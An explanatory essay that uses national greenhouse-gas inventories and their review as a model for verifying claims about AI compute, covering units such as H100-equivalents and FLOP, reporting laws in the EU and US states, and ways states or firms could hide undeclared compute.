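# What greenhouse-gas reporting and checking suggests for verifying claims about AI development

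## How emissions reporting works, and what it would be compared with in AI

In greenhouse-gas reporting, each country's government calculates how much carbon dioxide, methane and other warming gases the country emits, using methods that governments have agreed on, and publishes the result. Outside experts review the report and comment on it, but they cannot punish anyone for a bad one. Other scientists also estimate the same emissions, without needing anyone's permission, in some cases by measuring gases in the air.

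Checking what companies and states say about their artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer problem, and no international routine of this kind exists for it. Developers announce how much computing capacity they have, what they have trained and how they tested it, and outsiders mostly have to take their word. But large AI projects use chips, buildings and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide, much as a power station uses coal. Emissions reporting could therefore serve as a model, though how far the resemblance holds depends on the details of both.

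### What goes into an inventory

An inventory is a country's own account of its greenhouse-gas emissions for a calendar year, by source and gas. It also covers removals, such as the carbon dioxide that growing forests take up. Countries group the sources into sectors, mainly energy, industry, agriculture and land use, and waste. They divide sectors into categories such as transport, and divide those further, for example into cars. Compilers estimate emissions at the lowest level and add them up to get the totals. *Introduction to National GHG Inventories* (Goodwin, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) describes the finished inventory as a set of standard tables plus a written report that documents the data and methods.

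People who compile emissions reports usually calculate emissions and rarely measure them at the chimney. The most common simple method multiplies activity data by an emission factor. Activity data give the amount of some activity, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burned, and the emission factor gives the emissions per unit of that activity. A primer from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2008), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, explains this method.

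Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Suppose a country burns 1,000 tonnes of ordinary power-station coal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) reprints the IPCC's default values for this fuel, which the tables list as "other bituminous coal". A thousand tonnes of it hold 25.8 terajoules of energy, and each terajoule releases 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

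25.8 TJ × 94.6 t CO2 per TJ ≈ 2,441 t CO2

The carbon dioxide weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. Estimating emissions from some sources takes more than one multiplication. Rubbish in a landfill, for example, gives off methane for years, so compilers model its decay.

Even a simple estimate of coal emissions, tonnage multiplied by an emission factor, can be wrong in two ways. The tonnage may be false because a mine sold coal off the books or a ministry altered the figure. Or the default factor may not fit because the country's coal is damper or dirtier than the default assumes. Experts can usually settle questions about the factor by testing samples, but the tonnage depends on accurate records and honest reporting. Both kinds of error have counterparts in AI.

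### Who compiles it, who sets the methods, who receives it

The mix of people and organizations that compiles an inventory varies by country. Goodwin and colleagues list environment, energy, transport and agriculture ministries, statistics agencies, research institutes, private firms and individual consultants. Much of the raw data comes from statistics that governments already collect for other reasons.

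The methods come from the IPCC. More than 250 authors, nominated by governments and international organisations, wrote its 2006 guidelines. Experts reviewed the draft, then experts and governments reviewed it again, sending in over 6,000 comments before the panel adopted the text. This process is slow, but it makes it hard for a country to complain afterwards that a rival wrote the rules. The panel also keeps a public database of emission factors, which provides newer numbers. The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that compilers are responsible for how they use it.

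Countries send their inventories to the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments first promised to publish them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a transparency framework with one set of rules for nearly all countries. The UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) sets out those rules, which require every party to use the 2006 guidelines, name the national body responsible for the inventory, and describe how that body prepares and approves the figures. The secretariat posts the reports online.

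### The timetable

Developed countries file a greenhouse-gas inventory every year, under guidelines in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014). Under the Paris Agreement, parties also file a biennial transparency report, which includes an inventory and information on climate targets and finance. The first was due on 31 December 2024 and the second is due on 31 December 2026. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

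In either case, the latest year in the inventory can be no more than two years before the year of filing. Developing countries that need leeway can make it three, and they decide for themselves whether they need it. The table shows what this means for a reader who wants a current figure. The April date is only an example.

| Report | Newest year it must cover | Time since that year ended, at filing | Same, just before the next report |
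|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory, filed April 2026 | 2024 | about 15 months | about 27 months |
| Biennial report, filed 31 December 2026 | 2024 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Biennial report with the extra leeway | 2023 | 3 years | 5 years |

Not all parties keep to the timetable. By 17 November 2026 the secretariat had received 140 first biennial reports from the agreement's nearly 200 parties, and expert teams had finished 112 reviews, according to the draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Governments never adopted the draft, which failed to find consensus at that month's climate conference (Stiell, *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, 2026), but the disagreement does not affect the counts. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026) judges the first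 round a solid start with constructive reviews. Its main complaint is that the public stage, where governments question one another about their reports, drew far less attention than the framework's designers had hoped.

### Four features that might transfer

Countries' emissions inventories are comparable because they use a shared unit. Countries report each gas in tonnes, then convert the amounts to CO2-equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide. This allows emissions from cattle and cement works to be added into one total. The closest unit in AI is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip.

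Methods also come in tiers, from default factors like the one for coal up to detailed models and measurements. A country with a small statistics office can therefore take part from the start and improve later. The UNFCCC rules let a party that lacks resources use the lowest tier even for a major source, as long as it documents why.

Expert teams review countries' reports but cannot enforce the rules, and they must work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". They may point out where a report falls short of the rules, but they may not make political judgments or rule on whether a country's climate target is good enough. These limits may be why so many governments submit to review. An AI scheme that needed rival powers to join would face the same trade-off between stronger review and wider participation.

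Independent monitoring takes place outside the Paris rules. Anyone with the instruments can sample the atmosphere, and anyone with the statistics can recalculate emissions. Outsiders are often faster too. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, published *Six of the 16 major emitters reduced their emissions in 2025* (2026) in early September 2026, almost four months before the deadline for official reports that need only cover emissions up to 2024. But the Centre works largely from energy and production statistics, many of which come from governments, so its figures are a weaker check on a dishonest government than atmospheric measurements would be.

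### Chips, data centers and FLOP

Computation leaves nothing in the air to sample, so an outsider checking AI has to rely on other evidence. Understanding what evidence exists requires a little background on how developers make and run AI systems.

Developers build a modern AI model by setting up a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers, feeding it enormous amounts of data, and running a procedure that changes the numbers little by little until the model performs well. This process is called training, and the term also covers later rounds that change an existing model. Running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. One training run may occupy thousands of chips for months. A single answer needs very little computing, but a popular service produces a great many answers.

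Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a processor built to do a huge number of these calculations at once. A data center is a building that houses the chips, the networks that connect them, and the power and cooling equipment.

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. Take a made-up run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40% of their peak on average, a share that engineers call utilisation:

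10,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This calculation has the same form as the coal calculation. The numbers of chips and days are the activity data, and the amount of computation each chip does in a day corresponds to the emission factor. An outsider might be able to count the chips but would find the 40% figure much harder to check.

People in AI use "compute" to mean both the capacity of a stock of chips and the work those chips actually did. A company can leave some of its capacity idle, so a claim about capacity is different from a claim about work done.

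### Why large-scale AI leaves traces

An AI chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws a kilowatt or more, about as much as a small electric heater. A company needs at least 100 megawatts to run 100,000 of them. Buying the chips, constructing the buildings and connecting them to the grid all involve other parties, who keep their own records.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes a more general case for checking compute. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, requires compute. Chips can be counted, and clusters of them are easier to detect than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Few companies are involved, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

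These points seem right, but they support checks on quantity much better than checks on purpose. The Board itself notes that tamper-detecting power meters could measure how much energy chips use over time, but not what the chips are computing. Coal plants don't present this problem, because burning a tonne of coal emits about the same amount of carbon dioxide whatever the electricity is used for.

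If computing for frontier training kept growing at anything like its past rate, the emissions timetable would also be close to useless for AI without large changes. The Board estimates that this computing doubled about every six months over a decade, based on data that run to about 2023. At that rate, the largest runs would grow sixteenfold in two years, which is how old the newest figures in a biennial emissions report are when it is due.

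Self-reporting is worth considering mainly because nobody knows whether engineers can build verification into chips well enough for rival states to rely on it. The Board found that some experts thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. It expects any gradual approach to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting, but insists that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. Emissions reporting is a worked-out example of how to combine the two.

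### What counts as a claim

A claim about AI development is a statement by a company or a state about the AI capacity it has, or about what it does with that capacity, in terms definite enough to be true or false. Some invented examples:

- A company states that it operates 300,000 AI chips at five sites.
- A government states that nobody on its territory trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP last year.
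- A developer states that one of its data centers runs only inference.

The chip count looks most like a line in an emissions inventory. The government's statement is harder to check because it is about something that did not happen, so checkers have to look for undeclared compute. The inference claim is about how compute is used, which is where electricity bills help least. The Board's list of things worth verifying also includes safety tests, training data and the results of capability evaluations, and physical traces are little or no help in checking most of those.

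The Board warns that even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of a data center, could give away strategically sensitive information. Emissions reporting has a milder form of this problem, so the UNFCCC rules let a country mark a table entry as confidential or combine sources to protect business and military information. A government filling in an AI inventory might well be most reluctant to disclose the entries that others most want to read.

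Designing or judging such a scheme involves roughly the following steps. The first is to define the claim, then the unit that expresses it, and then the boundary, which sets whose chips count and at which sites. Next, the declaring party estimates its figure with methods that suit its data, and outside experts review the result. The next step is to compare the figure with independent evidence from chip production and sales, observations of data centers, and any source that can show what the chips are doing. The last step is to interpret any gaps, since a mismatch may expose a lie or may arise because two honest parties counted different things.

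## Deciding which claim is to be checked

Claims about AI development differ in what it would take to prove or refute them, and this determines how much a checker can borrow from emissions reporting. Nearly all of these claims are about a stock, a flow, an absence or a property.

A stock is an amount that exists on a given date, such as a company's 300,000 AI chips. A checker can in principle confirm it by counting. How hard a false figure is to refute depends on whether the declaring party has reason to overstate or understate the amount. A company that wants to impress investors may overstate its chips, and a checker can expose this by showing that nobody ever sold it that many. A state that has promised to stay under a limit has reason to understate its chips, and a checker then has to find the ones it left out. Governments that report emissions mostly have reason to understate them too.

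A flow is an amount of activity over a period. A claim about a flow might be that a training run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or that a country emitted 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Emissions inventories consist of flows, though compilers calculate some of them from stocks, for example by multiplying the number of dairy cows by the methane an average cow emits in a year. A training run is hard to reconstruct afterwards because the chips look the same whether they were used to train a model, used to serve customers or left idle. The remaining evidence is the electricity record, the finished model and the developer's own logs.

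Claims of absence include "no training run here exceeded the limit" and "we have no hidden data centers". One counterexample refutes such a claim, but to confirm it the checker has to know about all the capacity that could have been used for the forbidden activity, and then account for how that capacity was used.

A property is a fact about a model or how its developer made it. For example, a developer might claim that the training data contained no dangerous biological sequences, or that it ran a certain safety test before release. Counting chips can't verify such claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, because the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are not good enough. A developer can therefore make an honest claim about a model's properties that turns out to be wrong.

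| Claim | Invented example | Evidence that bears on it | Nearest thing in emissions reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | "We operate 300,000 AI chips." | Production and sales records; size and power supply of data centers | Activity data such as a count of cattle |
| Flow | "This run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP." | Number of chips, length of the run, electricity use, logs | A year's emissions from power stations |
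| Absence of an activity | "Nobody here trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP." | A full account of what known chips did, plus evidence that there are no others | A table entry saying that a source does not occur in the country |
| Absence of a facility | "We have no undeclared data centers." | Chips that sales records cannot place, satellite images, informants | The completeness of the list of sources |
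| Property | "We tested this model for biological risks before release." | The model, data and code; staff who worked on them | The carbon content of a fuel |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. A laboratory can test a coal sample without learning anything its owner much wants to hide, whereas a model and its training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that cryptography and secure hardware can get around this problem. Both sides inspect a piece of code, which then runs on the private data and releases only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in which each party kept its own data private. Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to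 break it. If so, a company may be able to prove claims about its models and data to its regulator well before rival states can prove such claims to each other.

A well-checked count of a company's chips can also settle some claims about how it used them. Suppose a company has 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at full peak for a whole year, which no real cluster manages, they would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A checker can therefore rule out a 10^26-FLOP training run on those chips in that year without seeing the company's logs. The count rules out very little for a company with 100,000 such chips, which could finish the same run in 29 days at 40% of peak. Even the smaller company could have done the run using other chips, including rented ones, so the checker also has to establish that it had none.

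### Declared and undeclared compute

That condition is central to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, in which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, even when a government is determined to cheat. They count AI as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their scheme requires organizations that own or use that much compute to declare both the clusters and what they do with them. A checker then has to verify that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

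Each of these jobs has to deal with two ways of cheating:

- A party makes a false declaration, for example by misstating how it trained a model.
- A party declares its work truthfully and hopes nobody notices that the work broke a rule.
- A party uses a declared data center for work it does not declare.
- A party has a data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that it never declared.

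If the checker can exclude all four kinds of cheating, then no large-scale use can have broken the rules. But a cheat needs only one and will tend to choose the one least likely to be detected. Suppose a scheme would catch each of the first three kinds 90% of the time but a secret data center only 20% of the time. Its real detection rate is then about 20%, and better audits of declared sites would not raise it. Baker and colleagues note that this is a simplification. A cheat may find the least detectable method too expensive, or may combine small violations of several kinds.

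A narrower claim needs less checking. A developer that only wants to prove it ran a certain test on a certain model doesn't have to prove that it owns no secret data center, but a state that wants to prove it trained nothing dangerous does. Whether a claim covers one activity or everything the claimant did probably affects the amount of checking more than any other choice a designer makes.

A national emissions inventory always claims to cover every source, which is harder to check than the accuracy of the sources it lists. Its total will be too low if compilers underestimate a known source or omit one. If a government reported its power stations perfectly but missed thousands of illegal brick kilns, reviewers who checked only the entries in the tables would find nothing wrong.

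The UNFCCC reporting rules limit honest omissions. A country may skip a source as insignificant if the source's emissions are probably below 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, whichever is lower. All skipped sources together must stay below 0.1% of the national total, so that small omissions cannot add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues see a similar loophole in AI, where a party could combine a little undeclared capacity with a little misuse of declared capacity. They suggest setting the threshold for each part of the check at half the threshold for the whole.

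Atmospheric measurements include methane from both reported and unreported sources, so a good estimate based on them can check for errors in the known sources and for missing sources together. AI checkers have no equivalent measurement for compute, so they need different evidence to check declared compute than to find undeclared compute.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, meaning sets of methods that could each, if fully built, cover every way of cheating:

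- security features in the chips themselves, which could record traces of what the chips do
- taps on the network between chips, to compare the traffic with the declared work
- sensors such as power meters, together with repeating parts of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

They expect that a capable cheat could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are or how well they lie.

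Satellite images and public information appear only as less robust supplements. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy the emissions checks that need nobody's permission, because these sources are much of what outsiders in AI have to work with. But catching a secretive state is a very demanding standard, and testing a company's public statement about how many chips it has should be much easier.

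### What the law makes developers declare

The US government came closest to requiring an inventory of compute, but only briefly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A site would need 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second to reach that threshold. The government could have compared such a report with the site's electricity supply.

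In September 2024 the department proposed a standing rule that would require quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also uses a FLOP threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Commission guidelines of July 2025 use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computation, training time and energy that went into them, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, though some open-source models are exempt. An official can check these figures against each other, since a training run that used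 very little energy cannot have done a very large amount of computation.

The public sees much less. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act. But trade secrets and other information it obtains from the developers stay confidential, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not be enough to escape the rules.

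The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

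Three US states have passed very similar laws. California's governor approved the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws apply to developers of models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

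| Rule | Compute threshold | Who receives the information | State in December 2026 | Compute figure that someone could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for most models; 10^20 per second for a cluster | Federal government | Revoked in January 2025 | Location and computing power of each large cluster |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | European Commission; the public gets a list of models | Commission can enforce it | Training FLOP and energy, in confidence |
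| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public; Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | None so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Public; state emergency agency and attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | None so far |

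The state laws mainly produce safety documents. With each new model, a developer publishes a report that gives details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. They must also publish a framework for managing those risks. The states receive incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two, and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. None of these documents includes a FLOP total, a number of chips or the location of a data center. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the California bill's approach "very light-touch".

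These documents do contain claims that could be false, and nearly all of them are about properties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but that format does not help anyone find out whether a test took place. The independent audits that start in 2028 may help more. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and in New York and Illinois a large developer that makes one can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. But penalties deter lying only if someone has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

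One fact about compute does become public, though indirectly. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue operates its models in New York and isn't on the list, it is in effect claiming that it has not crossed 10^26 operations. Someone with a good estimate of the company's chips could challenge that claim. A company's entry on the list doesn't show how far above the threshold it is.

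The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger arrangement that computer scientists have been discussing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before granting access. The claim would then rest on two parties' records. But the Board warns that developers could get around some controls by renting data centers in other countries.

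New York could probably request better figures, such as training totals or chip counts, without a new law, because its disclosure statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires and the office may consider further reporting duties. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions that decide which developers the law covers. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A FLOP total from the developer's own logs does not meet that standard very well, and a chip count would come closer.

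## Choosing a common unit

Outsiders can check a chip count more easily than most compute figures, but 100,000 old chips can do far less computation than 100,000 new ones. Countries that report emissions had the same problem, since a tonne of one gas can cause more warming than a tonne of another, so they convert each gas to CO2-equivalent.

### How CO2-equivalent works

Compilers multiply the tonnes of each gas by its global warming potential (GWP) and add the results. To find a gas's GWP, scientists work out how much extra heat a kilogram of it would trap over some number of years after its release, then divide by the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide would trap over the same years:

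GWP = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of CO2

The number of years matters because the gases last for different times. Methane traps heat very strongly, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Methane's GWP is therefore lower over a longer period. The IPCC's fifth assessment report gives methane a GWP of 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years, so 10 tonnes of methane count as 840 tonnes of CO2-equivalent using the 20-year figure and 280 tonnes using the 100-year figure.

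Two invented countries show what this does to a ranking (all figures in millions of tonnes):

| Country | CO2 | Methane | CO2-equivalent over 100 years | CO2-equivalent over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle country | 50 | 2 | 106 | 218 |
| Factory country | 120 | 0.2 | 126 | 137 |

The factory country looks like the bigger emitter over 100 years, but over 20 years the cattle country does, by a wide margin. Scientists can calculate the GWP for any span, but which span to use depends on how much one cares about warming in the next two decades compared with later warming. The IPCC report said that no scientific argument favors 100 years over other choices. New York State's 2019 climate law uses 20 years.

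The Paris rules nonetheless require every party to calculate its totals using the 100-year values from the fifth assessment, though parties may add other measures. Parties must also report each gas separately in tonnes, so anyone who prefers 20 years can recalculate the total. This is probably a large part of why the dispute has done so little damage.

Agreeing on one convention let governments set targets for all the gases together. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an industrialized country could meet its target by cutting whichever gases were cheapest to cut, and countries could trade their surplus emission allowances. The convention didn't need to be accurate for this, because every country used the same values. Kyoto's first targets used a global warming potential of 21 for methane, well below the current value.

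### Converting chips into H100s

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the H100e. The research group Epoch AI compares each chip's peak speed with that of an Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at 1,979 trillion operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

"8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. That is imprecise but good enough for much AI work, and chips process such numbers faster. "Dense" means that the speed is measured without skipping zeros. Chip makers also advertise a higher figure, which applies only when many of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. An H100 would look twice as fast by that figure.

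Take Amazon's Trainium2 chip, with a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of them were running at Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025:

700,000 × (1,299 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 459,000 H100e

With a shared unit, analysts can compare data centers that use different chips. For instance, Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

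The chip's specification plays the same role as the emission factor in the coal calculation, and it can be wrong in the same way. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI, and the 8-bit speeds are double those. So 600,000 of these chips could be equivalent to between 170,000 and 243,000 H100e, even if everyone agrees on the count. An inspector could resolve most of this uncertainty by testing a few sample chips.

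### What the simpler units leave out

A chip count leaves out the type of chip. An Nvidia GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), while an H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. A company that truthfully declares 100,000 chips may therefore have about 15,000 H100e if they are all H20s, or 253,000 if they are all GB200s. The word "chip" also needs a definition. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 6 million GPUs from its newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Epoch AI points out that he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so customers had received 3 million packages.

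A figure in FLOP per second is ambiguous unless it comes with the precision of the operations. In a comment on *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader cited an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP) at the end of 2025. The reader didn't give the precision. The total is about 800,000 H100 equivalents if the official meant 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if the official meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

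Total FLOP is the same whether a developer used a few fast chips or many slow ones, but outsiders still have to guess the chips' utilisation.

Megawatts are an attractive unit because utilities and grid operators keep their own records of electricity use. But chips differ in how much computing they do with the same power. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates. Each row for a single Nvidia generation is Epoch's figure for the chip's performance divided by Epoch's figure for the chip's share of IT power.

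| Chips | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,211 |
| Nvidia mix, late 2025 | 945 |
| Google TPU fleet | 1,009 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 754 |

On these figures, 100 megawatts of the Nvidia mix gives 94,500 H100e, a quarter more than the 75,400 from 100 megawatts of Trainium2. But Amazon hasn't published its servers' power draw, and Epoch AI's margin of error is wide enough that the two fleets might be about equal. The difference between Nvidia's chip generations is much larger and is based on better data.

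A figure in megawatts is also ambiguous because it can refer to the whole facility's power or only to that of its IT equipment. Epoch AI assumes that facility power is between 1.1 and 1.7 times IT power. "A 100-megawatt site" could therefore have 59 megawatts of H100s, or about 40,000 H100e, or 100 megawatts of GB200s, or about 121,000 H100e. Growth in power can also understate growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more with each watt.

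### AI's version of the methane dispute

H100e measures arithmetic, which is only part of what makes a chip useful, and better data wouldn't fix this weakness.

When a model answers a question, which is called inference, it produces the answer in small pieces called tokens. The chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly during this process, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Training depends more on arithmetic, so a chip can be mediocre for training but excellent for inference.

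Two chips with the same H100e rating can perform very differently. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same processor, but the H200 has more and better memory, as the American think tank IFP explains. Epoch AI counts each as 1 H100e. In one test on a Chinese model, reported in SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Chip comparison*, an H100 produced 4,983 tokens per second and an H200 produced 16,508. The test covered one model at one response speed, so the usual gap may well be smaller, but a unit that counts the two chips as equal clearly misses some of the difference between them.

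The closest parallel to the choice between 20 and 100 years is the choice between training and inference performance in researcher Erich Grunewald's forecast of how much compute China would acquire in 2026. His estimate was about 320,000 B300-equivalents by training performance and about 670,000 by inference performance (the B300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips). He expected some 60% of the total to be imported H200s, whose strong memory probably explains much of the difference.

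His 90% range for the training figure, 150,000 to 600,000, covered his uncertainty about how many chips China would import, smuggle and make. The inference figure, 670,000, is still outside that range. An American official who wanted to show that export controls were working could quote the training figure of 320,000, and one who wanted them tightened could quote the inference figure, even if they agreed about every shipment. Which figure matters more depends on whether one worries about China training a stronger model or about it running very large numbers of copies of its existing models.

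The choice of unit also affects what companies build. In October 2023 the US government tightened its export limits on arithmetic performance, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the government stopped the sales. Measured by arithmetic performance, those chips equal only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If so, they were equivalent to at least 1.5 million H100s for inference. Any limit written in H100e would encourage companies to make more chips like the H20.

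One remedy is a separate unit for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that world capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

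An inference unit would be harder to keep constant than a global warming potential. Methane has the same warming effect whoever emits it, but how fast a chip serves a model depends on the model, the software, the precision and how quickly each user needs an answer, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Governments would have to agree on a standard test and revise it as models changed, and each revision would make some country look stronger.

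The Paris rules suggest an easier approach. If a declaration lists the number of chips of each model, as an inventory lists the tonnes of each gas, readers can convert those counts into training or inference capacity as they like. The parties still need one official total for limits and comparisons. H100-equivalents (H100e) would be adequate for much the same reason that the 100-year time horizon was for greenhouse gases, since the unit is simple and people already use it.

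### Effective compute

All these units ignore improvements in algorithms. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic, so a limit of 10^26 FLOP permits a stronger model each year. Effective compute is an attempt to correct for this. It is the number of FLOP that the methods of some base year would have needed to get the same result. If a run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the methods of 2023 would have needed three times as much to match it, the run counts as 6 × 10^25 effective FLOP relative to 2023.

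Companies have used this unit in their own policies. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, for example, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute. This use seems sensible because a developer knows its own methods and needs only a rough figure to decide when to run tests.

An outside auditor is in a much worse position. The auditor can compare the 2 × 10^25 figure with the chips and electricity used, but the "three times" figure describes a training run that never happened, so someone has to extrapolate it from smaller experiments, using methods the developer regards as trade secrets.

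The multiplier also depends on which tests define "the same result". The closest evidence is about inference. A reply in the comments under *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, describes rerunning the analysis on three other benchmarks. The results were broadly similar but much noisier. One of the two methods gave slower progress on a test of scientific programming and faster progress at the top end of a test of hard science questions, though that top group contained only two data points.

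*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) gives a better idea of how large the problem could be. Zhu used benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for model quality and found that the adjusted prices fell by about half each year. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions during training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the measured rate of price change shifted by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If effective compute is as sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, an auditor and a developer could agree on which of two models is better but disagree widely on how much effective compute separates them.

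Effective compute is closer than FLOP to what people fear from AI, which also makes it harder to measure. Climate negotiators chose a unit further from what people care about, weighting gases by the heat they trap rather than by the harm to harvests or coastlines. Weights based on harm would have been far harder to agree on.

### Matching the unit to the claim

| Unit | Claims it is fit to verify | Main way it misleads |
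|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, by model | A stock on a given date, or deliveries to a buyer | Unclear definition of a chip |
| H100e | The size of a mixed stock; the most training it could do | Understates chips with strong memory |
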